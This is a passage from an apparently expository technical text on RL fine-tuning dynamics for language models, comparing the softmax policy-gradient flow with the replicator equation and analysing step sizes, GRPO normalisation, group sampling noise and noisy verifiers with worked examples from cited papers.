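z_i ← z_i + ηR(1 − p_i), if the learner drew action i

z_i ← z_i − ηR p_i, if the learner drew any other action

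Suppose a training run keeps drawing the worse of two actions. As that action's probability p_i approaches one, the factor 1 − p_i approaches zero, so each draw changes the logits less. After 100 such draws from even odds, with η = 0.1 and R = 0.9, the better action still has a probability of about 0.058. Under Cross learning, its probability would be 0.00004.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used this property to prove that softmax stochastic gradient converges to the best action with a small constant step. The noise in the updates also fades as progress slows, so the learner need not shrink the step to suppress it. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) then proved that the policy converges to the best action with probability one for any constant step, however large. Both proofs assume that no two actions have the same average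 reward, which is rarely true of a prompt with several correct answers.

The sampled natural policy gradient, which follows the replicator equation on average, can lock in to a wrong action. It divides each reward by the sampled action's probability, so its updates stay large even when one action dominates. The softmax gradient follows a different equation on average and cannot lock in to a wrong action.

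The guarantee for softmax, however, holds only in the limit of infinite time. *Small steps no more* simulated a problem with four actions for a million updates, using ten random seeds per step size. Every run with a step size of 1 or 10 converged quickly. At the end, one of the ten runs with a step size of 100 was still far from the best reward, as were three of the ten with a step size of 1,000. In those runs, the policy had put nearly all its probability on a suboptimal action. The theorem implies that they would eventually recover, but in a training run of realistic length, such slow recovery is hardly different from permanent failure.

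Later work measures this shortfall as regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. For two actions, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, found a threshold for the step size close to Δ, the gap between the actions' average rewards. Regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of updates T if the step is slightly below Δ or smaller, but with larger steps it grows as a power of T on some problems. For Δ = 0.1 and a step of 0.2, it grows at least roughly as √T on such problems. In their example, the worse action always gives a reward of 0 and the better one gives +1 or −1, averaging 0.1. A run of early −1 rewards makes the better action so unlikely that the learner hardly ever tries it again.

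With more actions, the step must be smaller. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a problem with one best action, one that is worse by a small Δ, and many bad ones. As the bad actions lose probability, the top two gain it unequally. Unless the step is of order Δ² or smaller, noise determines which of the two dominates before the difference in their rewards can. Regret then grows in proportion to the length of the run. This resembles fine-tuning on a hard prompt, where a few good strategies compete among many bad responses.

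The safe step sizes in the theory are very small. In a companion paper on ordinary discrete updates, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, guarantees low regret when

η ≤ Δ_min² / (120 Δ_max log(nk))

for k actions and n updates. With 100 actions, a million updates, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a largest gap of 1, the limit is about 0.0000045. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, allow a step of about 2Δ/k, which would be 0.002 for the same problem if the rewards had unit variance. Their result appears to conflict with Lattimore's requirement of Δ², but their regret bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of actions. When there are enough actions for Lattimore's example to apply, that term can exceed the largest possible regret, so the bound no longer rules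 out failure.

### A group of responses as a small population

In fine-tuning, the main source of randomness is usually which responses are sampled, since grading against an answer key gives the same response the same mark every time. This randomness closely resembles genetic drift in population genetics. In a population of N individuals, some types leave more offspring than others by chance, so a type's share p changes from one generation to the next with variance p(1 − p)/N, even if no type has an advantage.

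A group of G sampled responses acts as a small population. If Cross learning averaged its update over G draws before applying it, the mean change would stay the same and the variance would fall by a factor of G. In Kimura's formula, k would become 0.2 G/η, so G/η takes the place of the population size. With η = 0.1, increasing G from 1 to 8 would cut the chance of locking into the worse action from 27% to 0.03%.

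The noise depends on the number of samples per unit of replicator time, which is G/η because each unit takes 1/η updates of G samples. To this approximation, a group of 8 with a learning rate of 0.1 gives the same amount of noise as single samples with a learning rate of 0.0125. Larger groups make each update more reliable, but raising the learning rate in proportion cancels the benefit.

Subtracting the average reward can reduce the noise further without changing the mean update. If two strategies are used equally often and reach the right answer 95% and 85% of the time, the squared reward averages 0.90, while the squared advantage averages 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Using the advantage therefore cuts the variance of the updates to about a tenth. When the algorithm estimates the average from the same group, each response contributes to its own baseline. This multiplies the mean update by (G − 1)/G,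 which slows training slightly but doesn't change its direction.

Finite groups also make progress uneven. If every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group produces no update. At 90% accuracy, 43% of groups of eight contain only correct answers. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect.

Drift has its clearest effect when the reward gives no direction at all. Rad and colleagues consider a verifier that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. In their mean-field equation, the policy then stays exactly where it started. A run with finite groups would instead wander at random, and larger groups would slow the wandering without giving it a direction. (Equally good answers drift against one another for the same reason.)

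### Steps that overshoot

A large step can also cause failure without bad luck in sampling. The policy gradient gives the best direction for a very small move, and a longer move in that direction can make the policy worse. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025) derives limits on the step size for right-or-wrong rewards.

They average the gradients of the log-probability over the correct responses, do the same for the incorrect ones, and call the difference the Gradient Gap. Let Δμ be the component of this gap along the direction of the update, η the distance the weights move, and a the model's accuracy on the prompt. Then

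change in log(a/(1 − a)) = η Δμ + error, with |error| ≤ (L + 8B²) η²

B is the maximum length of a log-probability gradient, and L bounds how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If η is at most Δμ / (2(L + 8B²)), the error cancels at most half of the gain. Suk and Duan prove that accuracy then converges to 100% as long as the accumulated gain grows without limit.

With a much larger step, accuracy can collapse. Suk and Duan construct a problem in which every update points in an improving direction, yet accuracy falls at every step and tends to zero. This happens because a finite step has a second-order effect that favours whichever class of responses has more varied gradients along the update direction, since the responses that gain most from the step gain disproportionately. There are usually many more ways for a language model to be wrong than right, so the effect tends to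 favour wrong answers.

Suk and Duan's proofs establish how the threshold scales but not its exact value, although they call it sharp. They prove collapse only for one constructed problem and for step sizes of at least 60Δμ/(L + B²), several hundred times the step size they prove safe. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of maths problems, accuracy rose with the accumulated gain roughly as predicted. This supports the log-odds relation but does not show the step size at which a real model would collapse.

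Their analysis of individual tokens adds two further factors. The safe step shrinks in inverse proportion to the typical response length ℓ, and it also shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy:

safe step: proportional to Δμ (1 − a)/ℓ

GRPO's step at a fixed learning rate: proportional to Δμ √(a(1 − a))/ℓ

GRPO divides by response length, so its step scales correctly with ℓ, but the step does not shrink fast enough near 100% accuracy. The ratio of GRPO's step to the safe step is proportional to √(a/(1 − a)), which is 1 at 50% accuracy and about 10 at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may explain why accuracy sometimes levels off below 100%. This remains a hypothesis, because the factor 1 − a appears only in their convergence guarantee, and their collapse theorem does not show that it is necessary. If they are right, the replicator equation is wrong about such runs, because it predicts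 that the log-odds of a correct answer will keep rising at a constant rate.

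## Why does ordinary softmax policy gradient follow a different equation?

With infinitely small steps and no sampling noise, ordinary softmax policy gradient follows a different equation from the replicator equation, one in which each response's probability appears twice. When one response is strictly best, it eventually gets all the probability under both equations. But the equations can differ in which correct responses gain probability along the way, and they give very different times for a good response that starts out rare to become common.

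### Deriving the flow

Take a policy with one logit per response, and move the logits along the exact gradient of the average reward. That gradient, which also appeared in the derivation of the natural policy gradient, gives

dz_i/dt = ∂r̄/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − r̄) = p_i A_i

where A_i is the advantage of response i. The softmax function then turns this movement of the logits into a movement of the probabilities:

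dp_i/dt = p_i (dz_i/dt − Σ_j p_j dz_j/dt)

Substituting p_i A_i for each dz_i/dt gives the softmax flow:

dp_i/dt = p_i (p_i A_i − Σ_j p_j² A_j)

Each of the two steps multiplies by the matrix J(p) = diag(p) − p pᵀ, so the flow is dp/dt = J(p)² r, whereas the replicator equation is dp/dt = J(p) r.

The two factors of p_i in the ordinary gradient on the logits come from sampling and from the softmax function. A rare response is seldom sampled, so its logit receives few updates. The softmax function then shrinks the effect of each update, because raising a rare response's logit by 0.1 multiplies its probability by about 1.1, which is a tiny absolute gain. Cross learning has only the sampling factor, since it adjusts the probabilities directly. Exponential weights has only the softmax factor, since it adds every option's full payoff to its score.

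This difference was already known. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* compares the two equations, and *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) credits Srinivasan and colleagues with an earlier comparison.

### A correct response that loses probability

In the three-response example, A and B are correct, C is wrong, and the average reward starts at 0.70:

| | A | B | C |
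|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Advantage | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Velocity of the logit, softmax flow | +0.18 | +0.03 | −0.21 |
| Velocity of the probability, softmax flow | +0.079 | −0.002 | −0.077 |
| Velocity of the probability, replicator | +0.18 | +0.03 | −0.21 |

B is correct and its reward is above average, but its probability falls. Under the replicator equation, a response's probability grows if its reward is above average. Under the softmax flow, it grows only if p_i A_i, the velocity of the response's logit, is above the probability-weighted average of those velocities. That average is 0.60 × 0.18 + 0.10 × 0.03 − 0.30 × 0.21 = 0.048. B's logit rises at only 0.03, while A's rises at 0.18, so the softmax function reduces B's probability even though its logit is rising.

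The softmax flow changes the logits by exactly the same amounts as the replicator equation changes the probabilities, so the two are easy to confuse. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) points out this interesting parallel and correctly describes it as a match between an update to the parameters and an update to the probabilities. The match does not mean that the probabilities change in the same way in both systems, because softmax must still convert the logits into probabilities.

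The disagreement grows as training goes on. The table below solves both equations from the same start and compares them at equal accuracy:

| Accuracy | A and B, replicator | A and B, softmax flow | Time, replicator | Time, softmax flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.600 and 0.100 | 0.600 and 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.729 and 0.121 | 0.763 and 0.087 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 0.849 and 0.141 | 0.961 and 0.029 | 3.7 | 55 |

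When accuracy reaches 99%, A is 33 times as likely as B under the softmax flow and still six times as likely under the replicator. The average reward never falls under either equation. Under the softmax flow, it rises at the rate Σ_i (p_i A_i)², the squared length of the gradient, which is 0.077 at the start. Under the replicator, the rate is the variance of the rewards, which is 0.21 at the start.

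### How long a rare good response has to wait

Suppose that a prompt has one good response with reward 1 and one bad response with reward 0, and let p be the probability of the good one. The two equations become

replicator: dp/dt = p(1 − p)

softmax flow: dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

Under the replicator equation the log-odds of the good response, log(p/(1 − p)), rise at a constant rate of 1. Under the softmax flow they rise at the rate 2p(1 − p), which is nearly zero when p is small. Integrating each equation from a starting probability p_0 to 0.5 gives the waiting time:

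replicator: log((1 − p_0)/p_0)

softmax flow: ½ (1/p_0 − 1/(1 − p_0)) + log((1 − p_0)/p_0)

| Starting probability of the good response | Time to reach 0.5, replicator | Time to reach 0.5, softmax flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 5,009 |

The replicator's waiting time scales as log(1/p_0) and the softmax flow's as 1/p_0, so making the good response ten times rarer adds about 2.3 units to the first but multiplies the second by nearly ten. The 506 and the 6.9 in the third row do not mean that softmax policy gradient needs 73 times as many updates, because each rule's time unit depends on its learning rate. But no constant conversion between the units can make the two times agree in every row. A constant chosen to match the first row would make the replicator's predicted time for the third row about 24 times too short.

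Sampling gives an intuition for the 1/p_0. If a learner draws one response per update, a response with a probability of 0.001 is drawn about once in a thousand updates. Ordinary policy gradient does not divide the reward by that probability to compensate for how rarely the response is drawn.

The softmax flow also slows down as p approaches 1. Its velocity is the same at p as at 1 − p, so going from 0.5 to 0.999 takes another 506 units of time, compared with 6.9 for the replicator. Late in training, the probability of the bad response falls roughly as 1/(2t) under the softmax flow and exponentially under the replicator. A run that follows the softmax flow therefore keeps making small improvements for a long time, and someone expecting exponential decay could wrongly conclude that it has reached its limit.

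### Where the two equations agree

With two responses, the softmax velocity is the replicator velocity multiplied by 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the responses. This factor is always positive, so the same response wins, and the policy reaches that outcome by the only available path. The replicator equation therefore predicts the correct outcome and path, but not the correct timing.

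The velocities are also proportional when the policy is uniform. If each of K responses has probability 1/K, the sum Σ_j p_j² A_j is zero and the softmax flow reduces to

dp_i/dt = A_i/K²

At a uniform policy, the replicator velocity is A_i/K, which points in the same direction as the softmax policy gradient velocity but differs from it by a factor of K. In general, the directions match only for an instant, because the policy stops being uniform as soon as it changes.

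With right-or-wrong rewards, though, the two equations can follow the same path for the whole run. This happens if all the correct responses start out equally likely and all the wrong ones do too, because both equations then keep the probabilities equal within each group. A language model's starting probabilities for different responses are far from equal, so this case is mainly useful for spotting toy experiments that cannot distinguish the equations.

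With more than two responses and unequal starting probabilities, the two equations agree only on the final outcome. If one response is strictly best, both converge to it from any mixed starting policy, but the convergence proof in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* gives no useful bound on how long the softmax flow takes.

### Slow escape from poor policies

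In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) ran softmax policy gradient 20 times on six-option problems with random rewards and starting policies. After 30,000 updates, some runs had put at least 99% of their probability on the best option. Others were still stuck near a worse one and took many orders of magnitude longer to reach that level. The runs used exact gradients, so sampling noise can't explain the difference.

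In a more controlled test, one option paid slightly more than the rest, which all paid the same. As the starting probability of the best option shrank, the time to escape grew in proportion to 1/p, just as in the two-response calculation. Mei and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any learning rate up to 1, there is a starting policy from which exact gradient ascent can't escape before time

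C / (Δ × starting probability of the best option)

where Δ is the gap between the two highest rewards and C is a positive constant. The bound concerns particular bad starts, so it doesn't forecast the length of a typical run. Larger learning rates and normalised gradients, the obvious remedies, did not work well in their tests. Removing the factor p_i from the logit update gives exponential weights, and with it the replicator equation's faster escape.

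A third response can make matters worse by drawing the policy towards a suboptimal response in the first place. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and whose starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Under the replicator equation, the best response's probability initially grows at a relative rate of 0.85 per unit of time and the runner-up's at 0.75, so the ratio between them starts to shrink. Under the softmax flow, the rates are about 0.05 and 0.08. The ratio grows, even though the runner-up's reward is lower, because the runner-up starts five times as likely.

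Once the runner-up has most of the probability, the worst option helps keep it there by lowering the average reward below 0.9, which gives the runner-up a small positive advantage. The softmax flow multiplies that advantage by a probability close to 1, but multiplies the best option's advantage, about 0.1, by a probability close to zero. With these rewards, the best option gains on the runner-up only if it is at least four times as likely as the worst option. Below that threshold, the best option's probability falls, which can never happen under the replicator equation. From the start that Mei and Osband chose, ordinary policy gradient needed more than 7,000 updates to escape this state.

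Their remedy multiplies each term of the gradient by a weight that suppresses below-average options, especially rare ones. With this change, the policy escaped much sooner from the same start. They describe the escape time as logarithmic in the initial ratio of probabilities, which would match the replicator. But their bound also contains the number of options divided by the total probability outside the dominant option. Under the theorem's own assumptions, this factor is at least 1/p, where p is the best option's probability, so the bound does not establish logarithmic scaling in p.

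The two-response problem shows the same limitation. In its strictest form, the remedy raises the log-odds of the good response at the rate 2p(1 − p)², slightly slower than the ordinary gradient's 2p(1 − p), and the waiting time still grows as 1/p. The weighting removes the harm done by a third, worse option but leaves the second factor of p in place.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, bring the problem closer to language models. Mei and colleagues had shown that leaving a bad region takes a long time, but not when a policy would become highly concentrated there. Shang and colleagues prove that likely but mediocre outputs can attract probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Under the replicator equation, the best output would overtake a mediocre one after a time of exactly

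log(p_mediocre / p_best) / (difference in reward)

The replicator delay can also be long if the rewards are close, but it grows only with the logarithm of the mediocre output's head start.

An inaccurate reward can therefore train a better policy than an accurate one. If a mediocre output is more likely than the best one, scoring it lower than it deserves can keep the policy from getting stuck on it. Shang and colleagues also found that giving credit for partly correct answers can hurt training when the model is noticeably more likely to produce those than fully correct ones. Their theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and logits that are linear in the weights. It reduces to the flow derived above when the outputs' feature vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Their experiments on language models support the practical advice but do not show that real runs stall for as long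 as the theorem allows.

### Exponential time

For a single prompt with two responses, a waiting time of 1/p is consistent with the claim in some papers that softmax policy gradient can take exponential time. If the good response's logit is g below the bad one's, its probability p is about e^(−g), so 1/p is about e^g, which is exponential in the logit gap.

A stronger result concerns problems with many states, where each action leads to a new situation. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed such a problem with at most three actions per state. They gave the algorithm exact gradients and a uniform starting policy. Even so, with a small enough learning rate η, it needs at least

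(c_1/η) × |S|^(2^(c_2/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07, when each immediate reward lies between −1 and 1. Here |S| is the number of states, c_1 and c_2 are positive constants, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter, and it sits in an exponent of an exponent.

The problem is a chain of states in which delays compound. A key state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the key state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one key state takes 1,000 updates, the key state two places later takes about 32,000, the one two places after that 5.6 million, and the one two places after that 13 billion. For the natural policy gradient, the known upper bound on the number of updates does not depend on the number of states and grows only as the square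 of 1/(1 − γ).

In a single-state problem, the softmax flow and the replicator equation point in the same direction at a uniform start, so the slowness here comes from the chain of states. A language model that writes token by token also moves through a chain of states, one for each partial response, which makes the result relevant when each token counts as a separate action. However, Li and colleagues designed their chain to be hard, and they leave the constants unspecified because the numbers would not be informative. Their theorem proves that learning can be extremely slow even with exact gradients and a harmless-looking start, but it does not show that fine-tuning problems have this structure.

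### Papers that use the replicator form anyway

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) uses the replicator equation as an explicit approximation. Ahmadi and colleagues study diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually filling in masked words, and ask why training concentrates on a few of the possible routes to an answer. In an appendix, they derive the replicator equation by assuming that each logit grows at the rate r_i. They note that ordinary gradient ascent follows a different equation, the softmax flow, which they also write out. They call the replicator equation an "idealized simplification" and use it because it is easy to solve.

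Both flows concentrate probability on the higher-scoring routes, but at different speeds. In the two-response problem, the odds of the good response grow exponentially under the replicator equation but eventually only in proportion to t under the softmax flow. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that their conclusion survives the simplification because both flows favor the same routes, but the two-response problem contradicts their claim that better routes gain exponentially more probability than worse ones under either flow.

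The simplification also hides a simpler explanation for their finding. Routes that end in the same text earn the same reward, so the replicator equation would keep their ratio constant, and Ahmadi and colleagues have to assume that training somehow gives the routes different effective scores. Under the softmax flow in a table with one logit per route, the ratio shifts toward the likelier route without that assumption, as long as the routes' shared reward is above average.

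Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one equation in the abstract and prove another in the text. According to the abstract, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities "evolves linearly in their reward difference". That is the replicator rule, d(log(p_i/p_j))/dt = r_i − r_j. Their theorem states

d(log(p_i/p_j))/dt = p_i A_i − p_j A_j

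which is the softmax flow. The two statements conflict on the very case that interests them, outcomes with equal rewards. The abstract's version would keep the ratio between such outcomes fixed for ever, while the theorem makes the likelier one pull ahead whenever their shared advantage is positive. Their argument for collapse among equally good outcomes therefore depends on the theorem. It also depends on the algorithm, although the abstract says that collapse occurs whatever the optimisation method. The exact natural policy gradient maximises the same expected reward and leaves those ratios alone.

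Rad and colleagues blur the same line for GRPO, writing its flow with J(p)² while calling it replicator dynamics.

Sinha and colleagues also conclude that the starting values of p_i A_i determine which outcome wins, because an early lead reinforces itself. This is true for ties but not when one outcome is strictly best. As a mediocre outcome becomes more probable, the average reward approaches that outcome's reward, so its advantage disappears. Mei and Osband's three-option problem is a counterexample. The runner-up starts with a p_i A_i of 0.038 and the best option with only 0.009, but the best option still wins after thousands of updates.

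## What do GRPO's normalisation and a noisy verifier change?

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a single prompt, this changes the speed of the softmax flow but not its path. Verifier errors also change the speed, and they reverse the direction of training if the verifier passes wrong answers more often than right ones.

### One GRPO update

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm uses these advantages in an ordinary policy gradient step. If seven of the eight responses were correct, each would get only +0.38, and the single wrong one would get −2.65.

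Write p, without a subscript, for the model's success rate on the prompt. In a large group the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the advantages become

correct response: +√((1 − p)/p)

wrong response: −√(p/(1 − p))

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) describes this as an adaptive weighting. GRPO mostly reinforces successes when they are rare and mostly penalises failures when successes are common. The advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This gap is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%.

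The effective payoffs therefore depend on the current policy even though the answer key is fixed. However, the standard deviation is the same for every response to the prompt, so dividing by it multiplies all the velocities of the softmax flow by one common factor:

dp_i/dt = p_i (p_i A_i − Σ_j p_j² A_j) / √(p(1 − p))

This is GRPO's mean-field equation for one prompt and a perfect verifier, where A_i is the plain advantage. In the three-response example, B still loses probability at first, and A is still 33 times as likely as B when accuracy reaches 99%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, follows the plain softmax flow.

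### Between the replicator and the softmax flow

With one correct and one wrong response, the equation reduces to

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² / √(p(1 − p)) = 2[p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

(Rad and colleagues use a single logit for the pair, which removes the factor of 2.) Near p = 0 the velocity is proportional to p under the replicator equation, to p^(3/2) under GRPO and to p² under the plain softmax flow. Integrating from a starting probability p_0 to 0.5 gives GRPO's waiting time:

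(1 − 2p_0) / √(p_0(1 − p_0)), which is close to 1/√p_0 when p_0 is small

| Starting probability of the correct response | Replicator | GRPO, large groups | Softmax flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9.8 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 32 | 506 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 100 | 5,009 |

With a conversion constant that matches the replicator to GRPO in the first row, the replicator's predicted time for the third row is about 3.8 times too short. With a constant that matches it to the plain softmax flow instead, the prediction is 24 times too short. Late in training, the probability of a wrong answer falls as 1/t² under GRPO, as 1/(2t) under the softmax flow, and exponentially under the replicator.

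All three flows change accuracy fastest at p = 0.5. Rad and colleagues point out that this agrees with experiments in which models learned the most from prompts of medium difficulty, but those experiments can't be used to distinguish between the three flows.

### Finite groups and clipping

The 1/√p_0 scaling holds only when groups are large enough to contain some correct answers. If p is much smaller than 1/G, where G is the group size, most groups contain only wrong answers and produce no update, and the rest usually contain exactly one correct answer. On average, the log-odds of the correct response then rise at a rate of about 2p√(G − 1), compared with 2p for the plain softmax flow. The waiting time is again proportional to 1/p_0, and normalisation shortens it only by a constant factor, which is 2.6 for groups of eight. Starting from p_0 = 0.001, groups of eight need about 190 units of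 time, compared with 32 for large groups.

The mean-field equation also leaves out clipping. GRPO often takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses, during which the policy moves away from the one that produced them. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clipping limits that ratio's influence. With the common threshold of 0.2, a response with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

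At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect. Rad and colleagues show that the ratios alter the average update only by terms of order η², and that a small enough η keeps the ratios inside the clipping thresholds. The limiting equation therefore stays the same.

With larger steps, or many steps per batch, the ratios reach the thresholds and clipping starts to limit how fast the policy changes. In a tabular policy with one logit per response, a correct response whose probability grows by 20% per batch needs about 34 batches to go from 0.001 to 0.5, however large its advantage. Neither the replicator equation nor GRPO's small-step equation includes this limit.

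### Mroueh's success amplification

Mroueh also leaves out clipping but idealises the algorithm differently. Each iteration finds the policy that exactly maximises the average normalised advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, the frozen starting model. The advantages are computed from the previous iteration's success rate. The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(advantage/β) and rescales, the same form as the replicator solution. Every correct response gets the same factor, so this idealised GRPO preserves the ratios between the probabilities of correct responses, unlike small gradient steps on the logits.

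The success rate p_n after iteration n follows a simple rule when written in log-odds:

log-odds of p_n = log-odds of p_ref + 1 / (β √(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε))

Here p_ref is the reference model's success rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The added term is always positive, so the iteration can only settle at a success rate above p_ref. Mroueh calls this success amplification.

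The theorem does not guarantee that the iteration converges. For p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, the success rate jumps to 0.75 and then falls gradually to about 0.68. For p_ref = 0.001 and β = 5, it jumps to 0.35, drops back to 0.0015 and keeps alternating. This happens because rare successes get a large advantage, which makes them common. Their advantage then shrinks, and the pull towards the reference policy makes them rare again. The two-response flow above cannot alternate, because the solution of a continuous equation in one variable never reverses direction.

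Mroueh tested the analysis by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, with β = 0.1. Average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the training data. The formula correctly predicts an increase, but a much faster one. At this β, it adds about 20 or more to the log-odds, so a question that the reference model solves 2% of the time should reach practically 100% after one iteration. In practice, GRPO takes a few gradient steps instead of maximising exactly.

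Success on some questions did rise quickly to 100%, while on others it oscillated. But Mroueh estimated each success rate from 50 samples, and sampling error alone can shift the estimate by about seven percentage points. The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* extends the analysis to variants of GRPO that keep the model close to its most recent version instead of the original one.

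### Why the sign of J decides the outcome

Real verifiers make mistakes. Unit tests miss bugs, and answer checkers reject correct answers in unexpected formats. Rad and colleagues describe a verifier by its true positive rate (TPR), the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its false positive rate (FPR), the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The difference is Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

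This J is a single number, unrelated to the matrix J(p). It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

Their model gives each recurring mode of reasoning, correct or incorrect, its own logit. All correct modes share one TPR and all incorrect modes share one FPR. A correct answer then earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the gap in average reward is J. The verifier accepts a fraction q = FPR + Jp of all answers, and the standard deviation of the rewards is √(q(1 − q)). The success rate follows

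dp/dt = J C p²(1 − p)² / √(q(1 − q))

C depends on how probability is spread within the two classes. To calculate it, square each correct mode's share of the total correct probability and add up the squares, then do the same for the incorrect modes, and add the two sums. With one mode in each class, C is 2. With ten equally likely modes in each, it is 0.2, and learning is ten times slower. (C also changes during training, because the modes within each class compete.)

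Everything on the right except J is positive between p = 0 and p = 1, so the sign of J alone determines whether accuracy rises or falls. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones should eventually take accuracy to 100%, because GRPO only compares answers with one another. One that accepts 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones should take it to zero.

### The Python experiment

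Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems. During training they ran each program's unit tests and randomly changed some results to produce chosen error rates. Each run took 1,410 updates with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They evaluated the models with the original tests and averaged over five random seeds.

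Accuracy started at about 12.8%. The last column below applies the equation at that accuracy, as if every problem were equally hard and C were the same in every run:

| FPR | False negative rate | J | Final accuracy | Change in points | Predicted starting speed, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.52 |
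| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.07 |

The sign of J correctly predicts the direction. The equation also explains why false positives do more harm than false negatives even when J is 0.3 in both cases. When most answers are wrong, a verifier with no false positives rejects nearly everything, so the rewards have a small standard deviation and dividing by it amplifies the signal.

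The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the equation predicts. At any given success rate and value of C, accuracy should fall at most about a tenth as fast as it rises with a perfect verifier. Yet it fell by 12.6 points, while the run with a perfect verifier gained 8.0 points in the same number of updates. Random noise alone is an unlikely cause, because the run with J = 0 had similar noise and did not collapse. The collapse was possibly so fast because all the problems share one network, so a single learned error, such as writing code that does not run, could ruin the answers to all of them.

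Rad and colleagues also claim that when J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not its final result. The Python runs are too short to settle this, since their final accuracies still range from 14.6% to 20.8%. A second experiment supports the claim better. They trained DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat on GSM8K with PPO, an older algorithm that assigns credit to individual tokens. Accuracy rose from about 24% to 63–64% whether J was 0.3 or 1. It stayed at 21–22% with J = 0 and fell to 1–3% with J = −0.1.

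### Is noise only a constant slowdown?

Even if the final result is the same, noise can do more than slow training by a constant factor. Write e = 1 − p for the error rate and take one mode per class. With a perfect verifier, almost every reward is 1 when e is small, so the standard deviation shrinks towards √e. Dividing by it boosts the learning signal from the few remaining errors. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the standard deviation stays above a positive number σ_0 = √(TPR(1 − TPR)) in the limit, and the boost disappears:

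no false negatives: de/dt ≈ −2√J e^(3/2), so e ≈ 1/(J t²)

some false negatives: de/dt ≈ −2J e²/σ_0, so e ≈ σ_0/(2J t)

The table shows the effect of a verifier that accepts no wrong answers but rejects one correct answer in ten, starting from 50% accuracy:

| Target accuracy | Time with a perfect verifier | Time with 10% false negatives | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.8 | 21 | 2 times |
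| 99.9% | 32 | 173 | 5 times |
| 99.99% | 100 | 1,675 | 17 times |

If the verifier instead accepted one wrong answer in ten and rejected no correct ones, the late stage would take only about 5% longer. Rad and colleagues derive both power laws and describe noise as "primarily" rescaling the time. That is accurate for the limit, but with false negatives the slowdown grows as the target accuracy rises. Even so, late in training, little accuracy is lost at any given time. After 100 units of time, for example, accuracy is 99.99% with the perfect verifier and about 99.8% with the noisy one.

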